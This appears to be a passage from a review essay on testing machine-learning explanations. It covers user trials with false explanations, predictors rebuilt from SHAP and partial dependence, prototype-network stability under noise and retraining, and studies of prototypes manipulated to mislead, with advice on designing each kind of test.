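If officers working alone get 70% right, both models help, and with their explanations the two are equally good. But the first model's explanation adds 3 points, and a false one lowers officers' accuracy, so they are using its content. The black box's explanation adds only 1 point, and a false one works just as well. Perhaps any explanation makes officers pay more attention, or makes them more willing to accept a prediction that is usually right. Without testing a false explanation, the bank might attribute that 1-point gain to the explanation's content.

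*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, suggests a way to build the misleading version. Some of its models are trained to give a reason based on a distractor rule, which shares no inputs with the rule that determines the answer. If a bank's model relies on debts and missed payments, the misleading version could cite postcode and time at the current address. It should match the real explanation in length and style, and the researchers should tell participants afterwards that it was misleading.

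Differences in accuracy between the models can also hide differences between their explanations. Testers can isolate the effect of the explanations by first comparing the groups on cases where both models make the same prediction. They can then compare the groups on a representative sample, with each model making its own predictions, to test the predictions and explanations together, as an organisation would buy them.

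### Predictors built from explanations

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer propose a test without human participants. They argue that if an explanation describes how each feature affects the model, software should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone.

One of the methods they tested, partial dependence, draws a curve for each feature. To find the height of the curve at three missed payments, the software gives every applicant in a sample three missed payments, runs the model and averages its predictions. Selbæk and Hammer then read off each curve at a new applicant's values and add up the results:

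g(x) = α₀ + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

α₀ is a constant that sets the overall level, and cⱼ is the curve for feature j, measured from its average. If the average score is 60, and ten years in a job adds 5 while three missed payments subtract 12, the rebuilt score is 53. SHAP and LIME give separate contributions for each case, so these are first averaged into curves. The test compares the rebuilt scores with the black box's predictions for new cases, or with the true outcomes.

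The table shows how well several predictors ranked the true outcomes. The black-box figure is an average over four kinds of model. The study used 13 real data sets, but AUC applies only to the eight classification tasks.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
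| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's advice to use interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. The additive model is less accurate than the black box, and the SHAP explanations convey almost as much about the task as the additive model does. An organisation could therefore keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown. Selbæk and Hammer add that their results don't settle the debate, which also concerns whether people can audit and contest decisions.

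The black box is more accurate in these data, but the gap may not hold elsewhere. It ranks a random positive case above a random negative one about 17 more times per thousand than the additive model does. Selbæk and Hammer's additive model has no interactions between features, although some additive models that include them are still called interpretable. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* cites a 2023 comparison on criminal recidivism in which interpretable models were as accurate as black boxes.

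The conclusion about explanations is weaker. A predictor can rank outcomes almost as well as the black box and still disagree with it about many individuals, which was Rudin's original objection to imitation models. When Selbæk and Hammer compared the rebuilt scores with the black box's predictions, SHAP reached an R² of 0.798, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always giving the average. The rebuilt scores therefore missed about a fifth of the variation in the predictions. An applicant whom the black box refused because of an unusual combination of features might find no trace of that reason in the SHAP curves. For an additive model, the sum of the curves reproduces its score exactly.

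Selbæk and Hammer defend the explanations' reliability by proving that the sum of the partial-dependence curves is the best additive summary when features are independent. Using artificial data with a correlation of 0.3, they estimate that the correlations typical of real data reduce R² by only 1% to 2%. But in their real data, R² for partial dependence rose by about 15%, from 0.702 to 0.805, when they let software rescale the curves, which suggests a larger loss than they claim. They also left out one data set in which partial dependence failed badly for one model, and acknowledge that this removed evidence of the failure their theory predicts.

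Above all, the study doesn't show whether explanations help anyone, because it had no human participants. Software can easily add up forty curves, and Selbæk and Hammer accept that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless in practice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' visible eight-feature model would get a perfect score because its printed terms add up to its prediction, yet people predicted its output less accurately than that of the other models tested.

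They also tested other automatic measures by damaging explanations by known amounts and checking whether each measure scored the intact version higher. Two common measures, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few features, scored the damaged version higher about two times in three. A developer who used either one as a stand-in for human understanding could choose the worse explanation.

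### How to design a trial

The task should leave room for explanations to improve people's decisions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants predicted whether students would drop out. People got a little under 70% right in a preliminary study, but simple models exceeded 95%, so the researchers weakened the AI. With the stronger model, people would have done best by accepting every prediction, so an explanation could hardly have helped them. A company testing its own product shouldn't weaken it, but if its model is that much more accurate than its staff, it should test whether explanations help them find the model's few mistakes.

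Trust and preference are poor main outcomes. In the first apartment experiment, people had more confidence in the small visible model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but followed the two models' predictions equally closely. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations led many participants to believe wrong predictions, yet participants said they would give up an explanation only for a model that was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

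Besides overall accuracy, a trial should report how often people follow the model's correct predictions, how often they overrule its wrong ones, and how long they take. Two groups can be equally accurate but use the model differently. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. Officers who follow it every time make 80 correct decisions. Officers who follow 70 of its 80 correct predictions and overrule 10 of its 20 wrong ones also make 80, but they catch half of the model's mistakes and add 10 of their own.

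The sample size a trial needs depends on the smallest effect that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each. Detecting the large effect on guessing the model's prediction (0.88) takes about 21 people per group, but detecting the effect on the three-bathroom apartment (0.19) takes about 440. Groups of 50, as in Kim and colleagues' studies, can reliably detect only differences above about 0.57 standard deviations, or 17 percentage points when the standard deviation of scores is 30 points. Rosenberger and colleagues' experiment with 108 people had a similar limit, so its null result does not rule out a moderate effect.

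A study needs enough people as well as enough decisions, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. It also needs varied cases. A thousand more participants would have made the estimate of the three-bathroom apartment's effect more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether the effect extends to other kinds of mistake.

Preregistration matters because a trial with several outcomes will often produce at least one favorable result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would follow the small visible model more closely, and their preregistration recorded that prediction, so readers can see it was wrong. Without a preregistered plan, a developer could report only the favorable result, that people were better at guessing the model's output. The plan should name the main outcome, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the cases on which the model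 is wrong.

Those wrong cases should include ordinary inputs as well as strange ones, and there should be enough of them to measure how often people notice the model's mistakes. The tester then has to adjust the results for how often the model is wrong in practice. Suppose an explanation helps officers catch 10 more of every 100 wrong predictions but makes them overrule 1 more of every 100 correct ones. If the model is wrong in half the trial cases, the accuracy of the officers' decisions rises by 4.5 percentage points. In a bank where the model is wrong 5% of the time, their accuracy falls by 0.45 points (0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1). The bank might still want the explanation if a missed mistake costs far more than a needless correction.

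## Whether explanations survive noise, retraining and manipulation

A trial with users tests only the explanations that one trained model gives for one set of cases. Those explanations may change if an image is slightly noisier or if the developer retrains the model, and someone with access to the model may make it display misleading ones. Noise, retraining and manipulation each need a separate test. Passing all three is still not enough to establish that a model is interpretable, as the example of the bank's account number showed.

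### Noise that leaves the prediction unchanged

A prototype network's display makes sense to people only if the network's measure of similarity matches their own. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on ProtoPNet with photographs of birds. They looked for faint noise that would move a prototype's best match to a different part of the photograph. In one example, the noise moved the best match for a prototype of a bird's head from the head to the stomach, with an even higher similarity score. The noise changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps, about 3%, which people can barely see, and the network still classified the species correctly.

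To find out how often this was possible, they took 200 photographs that the network classified correctly and tried to move the five best-matching prototypes in each. They succeeded with at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs for one version of the network and 93.0% for another. These figures measure how often an explanation can be moved by noise chosen for that purpose, not how often ordinary noise, such as dust on the lens, would move it.

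In a second experiment, closer to ordinary practice, the team compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, as might happen when data come from several sources. The trained network then gave much lower similarity scores to uncompressed photographs of those species, although people can hardly tell compressed and uncompressed photographs apart. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 80.2% to 44.8% in one version. The photographs of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so accuracy on the species with compressed training photographs must have fallen by about 71 percentage points.

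Because the predictions changed too, this experiment shows that the explanation was incomplete rather than unstable. The network had learned to use compression marks to help identify the species, but its display showed only patches of birds.

### How to score consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, replaced hand-picked examples with two scores. They used bird photographs on which people had marked 15 body parts. For each prototype and photograph, they drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the best match and listed the marked parts inside it.

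The consistency score is the share of prototypes that stick to one body part. A prototype counts as consistent if at least one part lies inside its box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. The stability score measures whether the box still contains the same parts after the addition of random noise:

stability = (1/M) Σⱼ (share of photographs x for which oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ))

Here M is the number of prototypes, oⱼ(x) is the list of parts inside prototype j's box, and ξ is the noise. Suppose a tester checks one heron prototype on five photographs.

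| Photograph | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after noise | Same list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beak, eye | Beak, eye | Yes |
| 2 | Beak | Beak | Yes |
| 3 | Beak, eye | Beak | No |
| 4 | Beak | Wing | No |
| 5 | Wing | Wing | Yes |

Before noise is added, the beak is in the box in four of the five photographs, or 80%, which is just enough for the prototype to count as consistent. After noise is added, the list stays the same in three of the five, so the prototype's stability is 60%. The network's stability score is the average stability of all its prototypes.

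Huang and colleagues scored several designs with five different image encoders, the ordinary neural networks that turn a photograph into vectors the model can compare with its prototypes. The table gives each design's lowest and highest results.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
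| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% | 78.4–82.0% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' own design | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

More than two-thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed to stick to one body part, even without noise. In this comparison, the more accurate designs generally had steadier prototypes, so steadiness didn't require giving up accuracy.

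In the example, the stability score counts photograph 3 against the prototype as much as photograph 4, although the box in photograph 3 still contains the beak. A prototype that matches the sky before and after the noise counts as stable, because its box contains no bird parts either time. The score also includes photographs whose predicted species changes, where a different explanation may be correct. A tester who wants to know whether the explanation changes while the prediction stays the same should leave those photographs out.

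The boxes come from ProtoPNet's original drawing method, which can mark the wrong place. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from how the boxes are drawn. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, use Prototypical Relevance Propagation instead in their collection of 22 measures. Testers could check how much the scores differ between the two methods.

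### Noise and named concepts

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about how well concept bottleneck models withstand noise. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute this partly to what each study measured. One found that the concept layer made the final label more robust, while another found that the concepts themselves were unstable.

Zhang and colleagues measured both in the same experiment. They generated pictures of birds with software and altered them either by making small continuous changes or by switching chosen concepts on or off. At every strength they tried, the concept model changed its label more often than an ordinary classifier with the same encoder, but only the difference with five switched concepts remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On a second set of pictures, with ten broad classes, both models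 almost never changed their label. They conclude that a concept layer does not by itself make a model more robust.

This is indirect evidence about interpretability by design, because the concept models were a kind that developers add to a network after training it. Still, measuring changes in concepts separately from changes in labels is useful for any concept model. If "hooked beak" flips from yes to no while the label stays "hawk", a test of labels alone will miss the change.

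### Equally accurate models with different reasons

A number called the seed determines the random parts of a neural network's training, including its starting weights and the order of the training examples. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained a French language model 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the seed. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, and they identified 100 models whose accuracies didn't differ significantly.

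They then used a post-hoc method to estimate how much each word had mattered in two short passages that the models labelled alike. Among sets of 100 equivalent models, the correlation between explanations was 0.13 to 0.15 for one passage and 0.38 to 0.42 for the other, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For a third passage, the explanations for two models emphasized punctuation and conjunctions, while the explanation for another emphasized nouns such as "parties" and "government".

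The experiment used only two passages, and the post-hoc method may have misdescribed some of the models, so the results can't show how much of the disagreement came from the models themselves.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, remove that doubt for prototype networks. They keep the encoder and the prototypes fixed and look for all the final-step weights that fit the training data almost equally well. Near the best weights w*, the training loss is roughly

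loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H records how fast the loss rises in each direction. Suppose a species has two prototypes, a breast and a wing, that usually match the same photographs, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Raising both weights by 1 adds 1.9 to the loss. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 adds only 0.1. The data say little about how to divide the weight between the breast and the wing, just as they said little about how to divide it between the bank's two income figures.

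In one prototype network, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight on another that looked fairly different, while performance stayed similar. The models before and after the removal would give different explanations for the same photograph, even though each explanation would be based on its model's actual weights. Full retraining could also change the encoder and the prototypes, so explanations could vary even more.

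Interpretability by design therefore doesn't protect a model from this problem. Madsen and colleagues reply that their language models use the same list of concepts and the same formula in every training run, whereas a post-hoc explanation depends on which model training happened to produce. A shared list makes two runs easier to compare, but the runs still end with different parameters, so one model may attribute a word mostly to "finance" and another may attribute the same word mostly to "law".

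Post-hoc methods have a source of variation that prototype networks don't. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that SHAP compares each case with a sample of background data, and drawing a new sample can change the explanation.

Small models can avoid variation between seeds. Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the share of adjectives. It always arrived at the same coefficients and so gave the same explanation, though its accuracy was only 88.9%. The coefficients would still change if the model were trained on a different sample of articles.

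### Whether disagreement between models is a fault

If each explanation is faithful to its own model, the explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. A bank uses one model when it refuses an applicant, and she is entitled to an explanation of that model's output. An explanation averaged over 30 models that the bank didn't use would be false.

Disagreement among equally accurate models limits what people can conclude from one model's explanation. If half of these models reject a loan applicant because of her debts and half because of her missed payments, the reason the bank gives her is true of its own model but is weak evidence of which factor predicts default. Bogaert and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a court could give a litigant any of many justifications for the same automated judgment. Each might sound plausible, but the choice among them would be partly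 arbitrary.

Advice based on a model's explanation loses its value if a bank retrains the model often. An applicant who spends six months paying off a debt may find that the new model refuses her for changing jobs. The old explanation was faithful when she received it, but she also needed it to hold after retraining.

Scientists who use a model to learn about its subject need stability most. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found that explanations hardly changed with the random seed for elite football but varied much more for university football. The paper interprets this variation as a sign that the university data support no single ranking of what matters. That interpretation is sensible if a tester has ruled out simpler causes, such as models that hadn't finished training.

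Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues see an advantage in having many good models. A dermatologist who objects to a prototype can ask for an equally accurate network without it, and software finds one in seconds or reports that none exists. Test accuracy held up when they removed up to 100 prototypes at random, across three image collections and six encoders. However, a company could also choose whichever accurate model's explanations look most presentable. Those explanations would all be faithful, but an auditor who saw only the chosen model wouldn't know what the company had rejected.

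### Explanations that someone has made misleading

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that a prototype network can stay accurate even when the prototypes it displays make no sense. They altered a bird-species classifier so that all its prototypes were parts of cars, and it still classified about 85% of the photographs correctly. In one explanation, the strongest evidence for the species was that the bird's eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

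Anyone would notice the headlights, but a user who isn't an ornithologist could easily accept prototypes taken from birds of other species, which makes that version more worrying. The best network altered this way reached 85.6%, against 87.2% for the same design with its proper prototypes. The authors also altered classifiers of skin lesions and bone X-rays so that their predictions could change for a reason that the displayed explanation hid.

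The car prototypes are faithful in a narrow sense, because the model uses their scores to make its prediction. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean a resemblance that people would recognise. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Their evidence shows only that the design doesn't guarantee meaningful prototypes, so some networks may still have them.

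They are more hopeful about concept bottleneck models, which have no stored image patches to replace. A user can also compare the labelled concepts with the picture. If a model labels a black bird's breast as yellow, the user can see that something is wrong. They therefore suggest considering such models where security matters. But they base this on the models' design rather than an experiment, and they say that nobody had yet tested whether someone could hide a false reason in one. Leakage is a reason for doubt, because it can occur even when a concept's value looks plausible.

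### Whose fault the failures are

Post-hoc explanations are fragile too, as defenders of prototype networks can point out. Baniecki and Biecek cite many studies in which researchers manipulated heat maps and other post-hoc explanations. Researchers have studied these attacks much more extensively than attacks on models interpretable by design, so the shorter list of known attacks on the latter may only reflect fewer attempts. The fragility of post-hoc explanations is a good reason not to go back to a black box with a heat map, but showing that an interpretable design is safer requires comparing both under the same attack.

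Another answer is that the image encoder is at fault. Hoffmann and colleagues' results are good evidence for this. When they used noise of the same size to change the predicted species instead of the explanation, accuracy in the two networks fell from 75.8% and 79.6% to 0%. Neural networks without prototypes are known to have the same weakness.

Hoffmann and colleagues also retrained the networks on noisy images, a standard defence. The share of photographs in which they could move a prototype fell to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on clean photographs also fell, to 56.3% and 58.8%. Mixing compressed images into the training data reduced accuracy much less. One network then scored 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original, and its similarity scores became steadier, though not completely steady. They present their results as "a call for caution" and don't dispute that prototypes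 are generally useful.

Encoders can also differ from one training run to the next. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, three encoders trained on the same data with different seeds fell into three different classes, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable. Adding the same prototype layer to each encoder may produce very different explanations.

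Knowing that the encoder caused the error helps the engineers who have to repair the network. It changes little for the user, because the encoder is part of the model that the designer called interpretable, and the explanation that moved from the head to the stomach was still wrong.

### How to design the tests

A noise test should use changes that the model will meet in practice, such as compression, poor lighting or a different scanner. The tester should try several strengths, report the results for each, and count only cases where the prediction stays the same. Random noise shows what usually happens, and noise chosen to change the explanation shows the worst case. A report should include both, because explanations that are stable under random noise can still change greatly in the worst case.

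The test also needs changes that should alter the explanation. Otherwise, an explanation that never changes, such as the account number, would pass. For text, *Prototype Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model built around prototypes, uses 3,500 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. It also uses edits that the model should respond to because they change the meaning, such as adding a negation.

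How many models a tester needs to retrain depends on how rare a disagreement they want to find. If one model in ten gives a different reason, 10 models have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one that does, and 29 have a 95% chance. Retraining a small model this many times takes minutes. Bogaert and colleagues' 200 runs would take about 27 hours at the speed they report. The runs were this fast because they reused a language model that someone else had trained, so their figures leave out any variation from that earlier training.

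Testers should vary one source of randomness at a time. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends this for starting weights, data order and the random elements that some training methods add. Changes in the training data are another source. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) divides the data into parts, trains one model without each part, and compares the models' explanations of the same image. It separates cases where both models are right from cases where only one is. If explanations differ just as much in both groups, they probably reveal little about why the predictions differ.

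Averaging explanations across models can hide how much they differ. Suppose a bank trains 30 equally accurate models and 27 of them refuse an applicant. The main reason is missed payments in 14, debts in 11 and a short time in the job in 2. An average would show missed payments and debts as nearly equal, though each model may rely on only one of them. The bank should instead report that debts were the main reason in its own model and in 11 of the 27 models that refused the applicant. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* advises treating cases with strong disagreement as uncertain instead of presenting one unqualified explanation.

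For manipulation, the tester has to say who might be dishonest and what that person can alter.

| Who might be dishonest | What they can alter | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant or patient | Their own input | Worst-case noise, aimed at the explanation as well as the prediction |
| A supplier of data | Part of the training data | Retrain without that supplier's data and compare the explanations |
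| The developer | The model and the display | Give an independent tester the model itself and let the tester choose the images |

Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker with full access to the model and data, which fits a dishonest developer better than a patient. Their results should worry a hospital that buys a classifier and sees only its best prototypes. Even inspecting the full set may not be enough, because they found that this can't immediately reveal a hidden cause that appears only in certain images. The hospital also needs to change parts of real scans and check that the prediction and the explanation change together.
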